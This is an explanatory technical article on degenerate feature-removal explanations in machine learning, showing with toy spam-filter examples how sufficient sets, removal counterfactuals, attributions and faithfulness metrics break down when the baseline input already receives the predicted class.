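# Degenerate explanations: when the baseline input already gets the original prediction

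## Explaining a decision by removing features

A removal-based explanation explains a single decision by a machine-learning model by removing parts of the input and checking whether the decision changes. If a bank's model refuses a loan but would have granted it without the applicant's record of late payments, the late payments belong in the explanation. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 methods that use this approach, including the widely used SHAP and LIME. Most of these methods need something to stand in for the removed parts, such as black pixels or an empty document. If the stand-in already gets the same decision as the original input, the result is a degenerate explanation, which is empty, missing or arbitrary.

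### A score and a threshold

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, usually by computing a numerical score from the input's features (the pixels of an image, the words of a message, the income of a loan applicant) and comparing it with a threshold.

A spam filter small enough to work through by hand has four features, one for each of the words "free", "prize", "click" and "meeting". A feature is 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. The score is

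f(x) = −3 + 4·free + 5·prize + 2·click − 5·meeting

and a message counts as spam if its score is above 0. A message x with "free", "prize" and "click" in it, but not "meeting", scores −3 + 4 + 5 + 2 = 8, so it is spam.

Explaining a score is not enough to explain the decision based on it. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, describe a lender who grants credit to someone with a fairly high estimated probability of default because the interest rate is also high. With a lower rate, the same estimate could lead to a refusal.

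### Why removal needs a substitute value

Most trained models cannot run with a feature missing, so we can't measure a feature's effect just by leaving it out. A network with 1,000 inputs is a function of 1,000 numbers and has no value when given only 999. Covert and colleagues formalize removal as requiring a function F(x, S), where S is the set of available features and the output must not depend on the values of any feature outside S. The trained model f is not such a function, so someone has to construct F.

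One way to remove features is to train a separate model for every possible set of them, as an early method named IME did. Four words would take 16 models, and 20 features would take more than a million. Covert and colleagues also point out the conceptual problem that predictions for the smaller sets come from other models, not from the one that made the decision.

One way to remove a feature that takes little computation is to keep the model unchanged and overwrite the feature with a value that supposedly carries no information. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) explains that people cannot physically delete a pixel from an image or omit a word from a tokenized sequence (text split into the units that a language model processes), so they substitute black pixels or special tokens.

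Let the baseline input b be one complete input that stands for "no information". Removing a feature from the original input x means replacing its value with its value in b. For a set of features S, keep(S) is the input that has the values of x on the features in S and the values of b everywhere else. If D is the set of all features, keep(D) is x and keep(∅) is b.

The default class is the class the model gives to b. For the spam filter, the natural b is an empty message, with all four features at 0. Its score is −3, so the default class is "not spam". The name fits because, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe, data-driven systems usually make some default decision when there is no evidence for a different one.

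### Sets of features and scores for features

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) divides explanation methods into those that rank features by importance and those that find a minimal subset of features that gives nearly the same output as the whole input. When the output is a decision, this subset is called a sufficient set, which is a smallest set of features that keeps the original class when all the others are removed.

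sufficient set: a smallest S such that class(keep(S)) = class(x)

For the spam message, "free" alone gives a score of −3 + 4 = 1, which is still spam, so {free} is a sufficient set. {prize} is also sufficient, with a score of 2, but {click} is not, with a score of −1. Ties like the one between {free} and {prize} are common, and a method has to report both sets or choose one.

Covert and colleagues group published variants of this procedure under the name "high-value subsets". One method looks for the smallest set of features whose score reaches a minimum the user picks. Others fix the size of the set and look for the highest score. An exact search may have to check all 2^d subsets of d features, so in practice the methods use greedy or approximate searches.

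Conversely, a removal counterfactual is a smallest set of features whose removal changes the predicted class.

removal counterfactual: a smallest R such that class(keep(D∖R)) ≠ class(x)

In the example, removing any single word leaves the prediction unchanged. The score is 4 without "free", 3 without "prize" and 6 without "click". Removing both "free" and "prize" lowers it to −1, so {free, prize} is the removal counterfactual. Both words must be removed because either is enough for "spam" by itself.

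Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation slightly differently, as a set of inputs whose change alters the decision and which is irreducible, meaning that changing only part of the set would not alter it. The smallest such set is always irreducible, but an irreducible set may be larger than the smallest one. Their definition allows any change of value, not just removal. They still recommend treating a change as the removal of evidence, partly because this shrinks the search. Only the case in which the evidence from income is gone has to be tested, rather than every income the applicant might have had.

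An attribution is a score φᵢ for each feature i that states its contribution to the model's output relative to the baseline. The best-known version is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and treats the features as players who join a team one by one, with f(keep(S)) as the earnings of the team S. The share of feature i is the rise in earnings when i joins, averaged over all the orders in which the players could arrive. As a formula, with the sum running over every set S that does not contain i:

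φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(keep(S ∪ {i})) − f(keep(S)) ]

The spam filter just adds up its words, so each word raises the score by the same amount no matter when it arrives. The attributions are 4 for "free", 5 for "prize" and 2 for "click". "Meeting" gets 0, because x and b agree on it. These add up to 11, which is the difference between the score of the message, 8, and the score of the empty message, −3. Shapley values always obey this sum rule:

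φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(b)

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the rule has at least three names in the literature: completeness, summation to delta and efficiency. The rule also holds for Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. For each feature, this method averages the slope of the output with respect to that feature along a straight line from b to x, then multiplies the average by the change in the feature.

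Not every attribution obeys the rule. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁·x₂, at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), removing either feature alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, so a method that removes one feature at a time would credit each with 1, a total of 2 for an output of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature ½. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, feature 1 has the same value in the input and the baseline, so it gets 0 and feature 2 gets all the credit, even though the model and the prediction have not changed. Sarpong and Commey regard both splits as valid answers to different comparisons.

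Attributions explain the score, but people sometimes read them as explaining the decision. "Free" has an attribution of 4 in the spam message, yet removing it leaves the message in the spam folder. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the same criticism of attributions in credit decisions. Suppose income and loan amount have the two largest weights behind a refusal. The applicant still does not know whether changing one of them would have reversed the refusal, whether both would have had to change, or whether even changing both would have failed.

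### What people use as a baseline

The most common baseline is zero. Ancona and colleagues used it in their version of occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop in the output. A zero baseline is usually a black picture for images, and it is the empty message for the spam filter.

Another choice of baseline is the mean of each feature over the data. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train image classifiers, Sarpong and Commey describe the mean as a uniform grey image. The mean works less well for categorical features. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that averaging a gender variable gives a half-female, half-male person who doesn't occur in the dataset.

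To remove a word from a text model's input, we need something to put in its place. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) list a pad token (the filler that brings short texts up to a common length) and an embedding of zeros (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model). In "claim your prize now", the pad token would replace "prize". They warn that the resulting input may be unlike anything in the original data, and that a model may behave erratically on such inputs.

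The remaining standard option is to draw replacement values from data instead of using a single b. Suppose one message in ten contains "free". Removing "free" from the spam message then means averaging the score over messages with and without the word, which gives 4.4 instead of the 4 from the zero baseline. In the sum rule, the average score over the sampled inputs replaces f(b). The replacement values can be drawn independently of the features still present, which is the default in the SHAP software, or conditional on them, so that they fit the rest of the input. Conditional sampling is more realistic but much harder to compute.

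Some baselines are specific to a field. Image methods often blur the region to be removed, though Covert and colleagues object that blurring leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains in place. For card fraud, Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that removing a suspicious foreign location could mean replacing it with the country where the cardholder lives.

None of these has become standard. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that tabular data rarely have a "neutral" reference point, and that choosing between zero, mean and median can fundamentally change the attribution. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) cites an earlier comparison that found the zero baseline unreliable and concluded that the baseline has to fit the task and domain.

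Tests of explanation methods do not settle the matter either, because they also depend on baselines. The benchmark *XAI-Units* (2025) defines its correct attributions relative to a baseline. Another popular test deletes features in order of their supposed importance and tracks how fast the score falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for linear models, which method does best on this test depends on how features are deleted. When deleted features are set to zero, the best order follows weight times value, which favours occlusion and Integrated Gradients, but when uniform noise is added instead, the best order follows the weights alone.

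### A real zero and a missing value

Much of the trouble arises because zero can already stand for a real feature value. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model of height, weight and gender, applied to a man. If men are coded as 0, a zero baseline gives gender an attribution of 0, as if being male made no difference. If men are coded as 1 and the model's weights change to match, the attribution becomes −10, even though the two models make identical predictions.

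Black pixels have the same problem. A black pixel can be part of a night sky or the pupil of an eye, and the classifier has seen many of them in training. In medical images, darkness may itself be the sign of disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, discuss recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where low values show that the normal muscle contractions are absent. A baseline of zeros nearly matches the diseased region, so the difference between input and baseline is close to zero there, and so is the attribution. Black patches can also change the prediction when they cover only irrelevant parts of an image. *Missingness Bias Calibration* illustrates this with a scan in which such masking flips the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

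A developer can remove the ambiguity by training the model on inputs with some features withheld. Covert and colleagues describe one such method, INVASE, whose model gets zeros in place of withheld features during training and so learns to treat those zeros as missing values. The spam filter, like any ordinary model, has had no such training. It gets the same four numbers whether a message never contained "meeting" or somebody cut the word from it.

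### What the baseline has to be like

Sufficient sets, removal counterfactuals and attributions all compare the input x with the baseline b. They assume that the model assigns the class being explained to x but not to b. Geiger and colleagues call this assumption "basic missingness", which a baseline satisfies for class y if the model's output for y at b is approximately zero (near neutral). They add that zero, blurred and noise baselines are all meant to produce low confidence in any specific class.

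For the spam message, the assumption holds well enough. The full message scores 8 and the empty message −3, so removing words must at some point take the score across the threshold, and the explanation should report the words whose removal does this. But the filter has only two classes, so it must assign one of them to the empty message. Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept this and generally reserve explanations from absent evidence for "non-default" decisions. People also ask about default decisions, though. A message whose only listed word is "meeting" scores −8, and the filter classifies both it and the empty message as not spam.

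## What fails when the baseline keeps the predicted class

When the classifier gives the baseline input the same class as the original input, the sufficient set is empty and a removal counterfactual may not exist. Both results follow from the definitions, so they hold for any classifier and any such baseline.

### Deriving the failure

Let keep(S) be the input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from the baseline b, and suppose that x and b have different classes. Then the full feature set D is sufficient, because keep(D) is x, but the empty set is not, because keep(∅) is b. So a smallest sufficient set exists, and it contains at least one feature. A removal counterfactual also exists, because removing all of D turns x into b and changes the class. Removing fewer features often changes the class too.

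Now suppose that x and b have the same class. Then the empty set is sufficient whatever x contains, and it is the only smallest sufficient set because every other set has at least one member. Removing everything doesn't change the class, so a removal counterfactual might not exist. One may still exist if some mixed input between x and b has a different class.

Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) call this kind of test "deletion sufficiency" in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*. They point out that an explanation can always pass it, and that on some tasks the explanations that pass are vacuous, meaning they give no information about the classifier.

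The derivation doesn't rely on any property of the model, so a more accurate classifier or a more thorough search doesn't help. Each remedy changes one of the premises. Freezing features or limiting the number of removals keeps the search from reaching b, and choosing a different baseline can change the class of b. Pertinent negatives and counterfactual images allow changes other than removal.

### Three messages

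The spam filter used so far has only one word that counts against spam. A filter with two words on each side shows more of what can happen:

f(x) = −1.0 + 1.4·prize + 0.8·winner − 0.9·invoice − 0.5·meeting

As before, a message counts as spam if its score is above 0, and the baseline is the empty message. The empty message has a score of −1.0, so the default class is "not spam".

| Message | Words | Score | Class | Sufficient set | Removal counterfactuals |
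|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | prize, winner, meeting | 0.7 | spam | {prize} | {prize}, {winner} |
| B | winner, invoice | −1.1 | not spam | ∅ | none |
| C | prize, winner, invoice, meeting | −0.2 | not spam | ∅ | {invoice}, {meeting} |

Message A has ordinary explanations. "Prize" alone is sufficient, with a score of 0.4, while "winner" alone reaches only −0.2. Removing "prize" from the full message lowers the score to −0.7, and removing "winner" lowers it to −0.1, so either removal changes the class. "Winner" is not in the sufficient set, but it matters here because "meeting" is still in the message and lowers the score.

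Message B has only four mixed inputs to check. The score is −1.1 with both words, −0.2 with "winner" alone, −1.9 with "invoice" alone and −1.0 with neither. All four are classified as not spam, so someone who asks why B reached the inbox gets an empty set from one method and no answer from the other.

Message C also has an empty sufficient set, but its removal counterfactuals are informative. It would score 0.7 without "invoice" and 0.3 without "meeting", so removing either word would make it spam. A developer who computed only sufficient sets would not learn that these two words kept C out of the spam folder.

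The answer for C can also depend arbitrarily on the order in which the search tries the words. Suppose a program goes through the words once and drops each word whose removal leaves the class unchanged. If it starts with "invoice" and "meeting", it has to keep both, and it then drops "prize" and "winner". The result, {invoice, meeting}, looks like a sensible explanation. If it starts with "prize" and "winner", it drops them and can then drop the other two words, leaving the empty set.

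*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes subset-minimal explanations, which contain no smaller sufficient set, from cardinally minimal ones, which have the fewest features of any sufficient set. The set {invoice, meeting} is neither, because the empty set is already sufficient. A single pass is reliable only if a sufficient set stays sufficient whenever features are added. C does not meet this condition, because the empty set gives "not spam" and {prize} gives "spam".

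### When a removal can still change the class

For a linear filter, a short calculation shows whether a removal counterfactual exists. After a removal, the score is the bias (the constant −1.0) plus the weights of the remaining words. This is highest when all the words with negative weights are gone and all those with positive weights are still there. If even that score does not exceed the threshold, no removal can change the class. So for a message in the default class:

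a removal counterfactual exists exactly when bias + (sum of the positive weights present) > threshold

For B the left side is −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2, so no removal makes the score cross the threshold. For C it is −1.0 + 1.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so at least one removal does. With a baseline other than zero, f(b) replaces the bias and wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) replaces each weight wᵢ. Removing words in order, starting with the most negative weight, until the score crosses the threshold gives a smallest removal.

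The four words make 16 possible messages, of which 4 are spam. The other 12 all have an empty sufficient set, but only the 4 that contain "prize" have a removal counterfactual. Without "prize", the positive weights add up to at most 0.8, which cannot outweigh the bias. The message with "prize", "invoice" and "meeting" scores −1.0. Removing only "invoice" raises the score to −0.1, and removing only "meeting" raises it to −0.5, so both must be removed before the message becomes spam.

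Nonlinear models have no such simple sum, because the effect of removing one feature can depend on which others are present. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a review that contains "amazing", "awesome", "horrible" and "awful", and a model in which either positive word cancels out with either negative word. Removing any one word changes nothing, because the other word with the same sentiment still cancels out with the opposing words. A search that tries only single removals would wrongly report that no removal counterfactual exists.

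### Attributions that point to the other class

Attributions can mislead when x and b share a class, though the shared class alone does not make them all zero. For C, they are +1.4 for "prize", +0.8 for "winner", −0.9 for "invoice" and −0.5 for "meeting". They add up to +0.8, towards spam, although C is not spam.

The attributions correctly add up to f(x) − f(b) = −0.2 − (−1.0) = 0.8, as the sum rule requires. The total is positive because C looks more like spam than an empty message does. Whether the model classifies C as spam depends on the threshold, which does not appear in the sum rule. Every input whose score is above f(b) but not above the threshold therefore gets a positive total without being classified as spam. Someone who reads the attributions as reasons for the decision would see a strong case for spam, but not the baseline score of −1.0 that outweighed it.

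Switching to another attribution method would not help here. Ancona and colleagues prove that all the methods they compare, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, give the same attributions when the model is linear.

Shapley values can also attribute the decision instead of the score, if the model's output is set to 1 for spam and 0 for not spam. For C, the values are then +1/2 for "prize", +1/6 for "winner" and −1/3 each for "invoice" and "meeting". They add up to 0, as they must for any input in the default class, because x and b now have the same output. For B, both words get 0 because no mixed input is spam. This removes the misleading total for C but leaves B without an explanation.

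Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that this choice of output can greatly affect Shapley values. They studied logistic and probit models with two independent, normally distributed features, and removed a feature by averaging over its possible values. When both features are at their mean and the intercept is positive, the Shapley values are 0 for the log-odds (the linear score) but positive for the probability and the yes/no decision. In other cases the signs can be opposite, so a feature can count for an outcome on one scale and against it on another.

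### Stricter tests of sufficiency

The empty set passes the sufficiency test because the test replaces the other features with only one set of values. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, call a set that passes this test a baseline sufficient reason, and distinguish it from two other kinds:

- A probabilistic sufficient reason keeps the class with probability at least 1 − δ when the other features come from a chosen distribution.
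- A robust sufficient reason keeps the class for every combination of values that the other features can take within some domain.

The probabilistic version has much the same problem as the baseline version, except that a class becomes the default by being common. If the filter classifies 95% of mail as not spam and δ is 5%, the empty set is a probabilistic sufficient reason for every message it classifies as not spam.

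Under the robust version, which considers all 16 messages, the empty set would be a sufficient reason only if the filter gave every message the same class, and then "nothing matters" would be a correct explanation. For B, the smallest robust sufficient reason is the absence of "prize", which limits the score to at most −0.2. For C, it is the presence of both "invoice" and "meeting", which sets the same limit. Both are good explanations, though the one for B names a word that isn't in the message.

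Robust reasons are harder to compute. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a smallest baseline sufficient reason for a neural network is NP-complete, which already makes an exact search impractical for large inputs. Finding a smallest robust one is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class of problems that computer scientists widely believe to be harder still. Even checking one candidate set is difficult, because the check has to cover every allowed combination of the remaining values. In practice, methods often restrict the check to small changes around x, so an empty set means only that no small change alters the class.

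Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to output a sufficient reason along with each prediction. The training objective rewards sufficiency, and it also rewards small sets because otherwise the network could always select the whole input. With a fixed baseline, the network can instead select nothing when an input is in the default class. The empty set is the smallest possible and already gives the right class, so selecting a feature can improve the objective only by raising confidence.

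Weinbauer and colleagues study another strict version of sufficiency, for data such as text, proteins and molecules, where one example can be part of another. Under their definition, a part is sufficient only if every example that contains it gets the same class. The empty part fails this test whenever the data include two classes, but the whole example can fail it too. If a message's explanation can use only words from that message, B has no sufficient explanation, because adding "prize" to B gives a message that contains all of B but is classified as spam, with a score of 0.3.

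They call an example like B a co-bound and prove that a method can give sufficient explanations for every example if and only if there are no co-bounds. Nine of the ten datasets they examined contain co-bounds. The problem disappears when all examples have the same fixed set of features. If "prize" is a feature of every message, with the value 0 where the word is missing, that 0 can explain why B is not spam.

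### How evaluation scores treat empty explanations

Scores that grade explanations by removal have trouble with default classes too. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark of seven text datasets in which human annotators marked the passages that support each answer. Such a selection of words is called a rationale. For a rationale r and an input x, the benchmark has two scores for how well r reflects the model's behaviour, where p is the probability the model gives to the class it predicted for x:

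comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing its words lowers the model's confidence in its answer. It also has low sufficiency, because keeping only those words lowers that confidence very little.

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), converts the spam filter's scores into probabilities, with 0.5 at the threshold. Message A then has a 0.67 probability of being spam. With {prize} as the rationale, the probability is 0.60 for the rationale alone and 0.33 for the rest of the message. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.34 and sufficiency 0.07, both good. The empty rationale does badly on both, with a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.40.

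For C, the probability of "not spam" is 0.55, while for the empty message it is 0.73. The empty rationale therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of −0.18, which is better than the supposedly perfect score of 0. Negative sufficiency also occurs in real data. DeYoung and colleagues report average sufficiency between −0.02 and −0.14 on a dataset of medical trial reports for all four ways of scoring words, including random scores. However, the classifier there was weak, and we can't tell from averages whether a default class was the cause.

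Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, also prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, and argue that choosing between these measures is not a neutral measurement decision. With a linear filter and a single message, the two measures always produce the same ranking, because both depend only on the total weight of the selected words. They can disagree only when words interact, such as when two words are each enough on their own.

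### Normalising by the empty input

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applies these scores to human rationales and reports a problem with the default class. One of its datasets, WikiAttack, contains Wikipedia comments labeled for personal attacks. Annotators highlighted the attacks, so they had little or nothing to mark in harmless comments. On average, they marked 35% of the words in attacks and less than 5% in other comments. The model also predicted "no attack" for an empty comment, so an empty rationale for that class was "perfectly sufficient yet entirely noncomprehensive".

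To correct for this, they compare each score with what the model does on the empty input. They first limit both scores to the range from 0 to 1 and reverse sufficiency, so that higher is better for both:

Suff(r) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r alone))

Comp(r) = max(0, p(x) − p(x without r))

They then define the null difference N as the drop in probability from the full input to the empty one, and rescale by it:

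N = max(0, p(x) − p(b))

NormSuff(r) = (Suff(r) − Suff(∅)) / N

NormComp(r) = Comp(r) / N

The empty rationale now gets 0 on both scores, and the whole input gets 1 on both, as long as N is above 0. For A, N is 0.40, and {prize} gets 0.83 for sufficiency and 0.84 for comprehensiveness.

On WikiAttack, normalisation worked as Carton and colleagues intended. Sufficiency for harmless comments had looked high, but normalisation revealed that the human rationales were barely more informative than an empty rationale. In FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to verify, normalisation removed most of the gap in comprehensiveness between "supports" and "refutes", which suggests the gap came from the model's bias towards one answer.

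The correction becomes unstable when x and b have similar probabilities. For B, N is only 0.019. The rationale {invoice} has a comprehensiveness of 0.20. Dividing by N gives about 10, which Carton and colleagues' rule lowers to 1. The rationale {winner} gets a normalised sufficiency of about −9, which the rule raises to 0. As a result, almost any difference between two rationales for B becomes a difference between the best and worst possible grades.

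When x and b have equal scores, N is 0 and both formulas divide by zero. This happens for the message with "prize", "invoice" and "meeting", whose score of −1.0 equals the empty message's, even though its words matter. It also happens whenever the model is more confident about b than about x, as with C. Limiting the result to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because the division has no result. Whoever writes the evaluation code has to choose a value for these inputs or leave them out. Either choice affects the average, and the effect can be larger the more often the model predicts its default class.

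*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses the normalised scores to compare models more fairly, with a sequence of zeros as the empty input. N also differs between models, so the comparison is least stable for a model that is nearly as confident about the zeros as about real text.

*Query Circuits* (2025) documents a similar instability in research on circuits, the parts of a language model that produce a given answer. The standard score is 0 when the circuit's performance equals the whole model's on a reference input, and 1 when it equals the whole model's on the original input. For one multiple-choice question, the whole model's performance was −0.04 on the original input and −0.16 on the reference input. A circuit with a performance of 0.10 scored 2.15, more than twice the score for a perfect match. The paper replaces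 this score with one based on how far the circuit's performance is from the whole model's, which gives the same circuit 0.

Some evaluations check only whether the class changes. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) sets comprehensiveness to 1 if the prediction changes without the k most important parts of the input, and sufficiency to 1 if it stays the same with only those parts. It then averages both scores over many values of k and many inputs. For message B, comprehensiveness is always 0 and sufficiency is always 1, even if the explanation ranks the words at random. Each such message in a test set adds the same amount to every method's average, which makes good and bad methods harder to tell apart.

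### An empty explanation and a model that ignores its input

The words of a message have no effect on a model's output only if all of them are null features. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) uses this term for a feature whose absence never affects the output, whichever other features are present. An empty sufficient set can suggest that the model didn't use the input, but it doesn't show that every word is null.

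By this standard, the filter uses every word in C, even if its output is just the class. Adding "prize" to an empty message makes it spam. Adding "winner" to a message with "prize" and "invoice" also makes it spam. Adding "invoice" or "meeting" to a message with the other three words turns it from spam into not spam. The sufficient set is still empty, because that depends only on the class of the empty message.

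In B, neither word can change the class, but both change the score. "Winner" raises it by 0.8 and "invoice" lowers it by 0.9, and no combination of them reaches the threshold. A broken filter that gives every message a score of −1.0 would also have an empty sufficient set for B and no removal counterfactual. But the attributions would differ, since they are +0.8 and −0.9 for the working filter and 0 for the broken one.

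Comparing only the full message with the empty one is a weaker check. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* proposes running the model on only the features an explanation omits and comparing the result with the baseline prediction. If the two differ, some of the omitted features matter. When the explanation is empty, the omitted features make up the whole message, so the check compares f(x) with f(b). It works for C, where the scores are −0.2 and −1.0. For B, the scores are −1.1 and −1.0, close because the effects of the two words nearly cancel out. For the message with "prize", "invoice" and "meeting", the scores are identical.

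A program that finds no removal counterfactual should therefore report why, in what Martens and Provost call a hyper-explanation. For B, it could report that the empty message is not spam either, and that "winner" is the only word that counts towards spam and is too weak to change the result. Removal alone cannot show that adding "prize" would make B spam.

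## Default classes in text, graph and language models

Martens and Provost (2014) introduced hyper-explanations in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* because their search method sometimes found no explanation. They were working on online advertising, where a classifier uses the words on each web page to label it adult or non-adult so that advertisers can avoid appearing next to pornography. Customers ask why the classifier blocked a particular page, and developers need to find the cause of its mistakes.

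### How SEDC searches for words to remove

Martens and Provost define an explanation as an irreducible set of words whose removal changes the class. Their baseline input is an empty document.

Their search algorithm is called SEDC, short for "Search for Explanations for Document Classification". It works as follows:

1. Remove each word on its own. If the class changes, that word is an explanation.
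2. From the sets that did not change the class, pick the one whose removal moved the score furthest towards the other class. Extend it by one word, trying every other word in the document.
3. Skip any extended set that contains an explanation already found.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a limit, which is 30 rounds in the published version.

The first spam filter gives the message with "free", "prize" and "click" a score of 8. In step 1, SEDC removes each word on its own, which gives scores of 4, 3 and 6 respectively, so the message is still classified as spam each time. Removing "prize" lowers the score most, so SEDC extends {prize}. Also removing "click" gives 1, which is still spam, but removing "free" instead gives −1, which is not. SEDC therefore reports {free, prize}.

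With a linear model, SEDC removes words in order of their contribution to the score, and Martens and Provost prove that the first explanation it finds is as small as possible. There is no such guarantee for nonlinear models. Martens and Provost tried swapping words in and out to find smaller explanations for these models, but this shortened the explanation by one word in fewer than 1% of cases and took up to two hours per explanation.

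### Why Martens and Provost explain only one class

SEDC is meant to explain why a page was classified as adult. Martens and Provost treat non-adult as the default class, because a page ends up there when it contains no evidence of adult content. They point out that when someone asks why a page is not adult, the answer is often just that it contains none of the many word combinations that would have led the classifier to label it adult. They also think that people who ask this usually believe the classifier has made a mistake and want to fix it. Those people need a different kind of tool, such as one that lets them tell the system why the page should count as adult.

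This restriction also guarantees that an explanation exists, because an empty page is non-adult.

Martens and Provost tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages, half of them adult, with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. They trained a linear and a nonlinear classifier on 90% of the pages and tested them on the rest. The linear classifier correctly classified 96.2% of the test pages and the nonlinear one 93.3%. With up to 30 words allowed in an explanation, SEDC explained 84% of cases for the linear model and 82% for the nonlinear one. The smallest explanations had 15 words on average for the linear model and 11 for the nonlinear one. Each explanation took a few seconds for the linear model and almost three minutes for the nonlinear one, mainly because the nonlinear model takes longer to compute each score.

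SEDC explained 90% of the harmless pages that the linear model had wrongly classified as adult, using 9 words on average. It explained 76% of the real adult pages, using 15 words on average. Real adult pages probably contain more evidence, so more words must be removed before the class changes.

Hyper-explanation 2, "too much evidence", covers adult pages for which SEDC finds no explanation. Some of these pages contain many words that each count a little towards "adult"; one had no explanation with fewer than about 40 words. Other pages contain many words that each count a lot, so the score stays above the threshold even after several are removed. Martens and Provost suggest showing the user the best partial explanation in such cases. An explanation always exists for an adult page, so a longer search would eventually find one.

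### Hyper-explanations for the default class

Martens and Provost expected people to ask about default decisions anyway, especially when an adult page had slipped through. They describe three situations:

- **1a, no evidence:** the model uses none of the words in the document, or gives them all a weight of zero.
- **1b, only default-class evidence:** every word that counts supports the default class.
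- **1c, default-class evidence outweighs the rest:** the document has evidence for both classes, and the default class wins.

For 1a, the hyper-explanation is a complete answer, and it may prompt developers to extend the model's vocabulary. Developers can use 1b in a similar way. SEDC can find an explanation only in 1c, and Martens and Provost suggest running it there to see which words decided the classification.

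The second spam filter, with the words "prize", "winner", "invoice" and "meeting", classifies 12 of the 16 possible messages as not spam. They fall into five groups, one of which does not fit any of the three hyper-explanations:

| Situation | Messages | Removal counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | none of the four words | none |
| 1b | "invoice", "meeting", or both | none |
| Only evidence for spam | "winner" | none |
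| 1c without "prize" | "winner" with "invoice" (message B), with "meeting", or with both | none |
| 1c with "prize" | all four words (message C), or "prize" with "invoice", with "meeting", or with both | yes |

The message with only "winner" scores −0.2 because its one listed word counts towards spam, but not enough to outweigh the filter's constant of −1.0. A hyper-explanation for this message would have to include the constant, and none of the three does.

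The constant matters for 1c too. In message C, the two words that suggest spam outweigh the other two, and only the constant keeps the message out of the spam folder. In message B, "invoice" outweighs "winner", yet SEDC finds nothing. So having evidence on both sides doesn't determine whether SEDC will find anything. With a linear model, a program can check the existence condition derived earlier before searching.

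### Why an explanation of a true default case can be useless

Martens and Provost warn that explanations for pages that really are harmless would probably be "fairly meaningless". They imagine an explanation that the classifier would call the page offensive if the user removed all the content words except the offensive ones. This is true of many harmless pages that contain a few suspicious words, and the user learns little from it about why this page is harmless.

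SEDC was also useful for adult pages that the linear classifier had missed. It found an explanation for all 46 of these false negatives in the test set. Removing only "watch" and "bikini" from a page with 198 different words made the classifier call it adult. On another page, the words were "policy", "gear", "found" and "blog". A developer can check whether such words deserve their weights. "Bikini" probably counts against adult content because swimwear sites are usually harmless, but some adult pages also use the word.

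The 46 successes don't show that SEDC would work as well on harmless pages. Adult pages tend to contain words that count towards "adult", so removing the other words can push the score over the threshold. A page about gardening may contain no such words, in which case removing words won't change its class.

The true label alone also cannot determine whether an explanation is meaningless. SEDC uses only the words and the model, so a harmless page and an adult page with the same words would get the same explanation. For a harmless page just below the threshold, that explanation might be a single word, as it is for message C. The true label mainly affects how people can use the explanation. It points to weights that may need correcting if the model missed an adult page, but if the page is harmless, there is no mistake to correct.

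When an explanation exists but makes no sense to the user, hyper-explanation 3 shows a similar training document with the same class. One page in the test seemed to be about investments, but the model classified it as adult because of words like "welcome", "searches" and "fund". The most similar page shared 44 of its 57 words and also had the class adult, so the developers could check whether that page was mislabelled. This does not require removing anything, so it could also help with message B.

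### A rare class can still be the default

*A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) compared SEDC with LIME-C and SHAP-C on 13 datasets of either text or behaviour, such as which films people had watched. LIME-C and SHAP-C rank the features with LIME and SHAP respectively, then remove them from the top of the ranking until the class changes. The comparison covered only positive predictions, where "positive" meant the rarer class in each dataset.

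For linear models, SEDC explained 99% of the predictions on average, with at most 30 features per explanation. For nonlinear models, it explained 89%, compared with 93% for LIME-C and 91% for SHAP-C. Ramon and colleagues attribute SEDC's lower success to a limit of 50 search rounds.

A search limit is an unlikely cause of the worst result, though. On data from the photo site Flickr, all three methods explained only 28.67% of the neural network's positive predictions, although inputs averaged only about three active features. Three features give only eight combinations to try. If the network had classified the empty input as negative, removing all three features would have changed the class.

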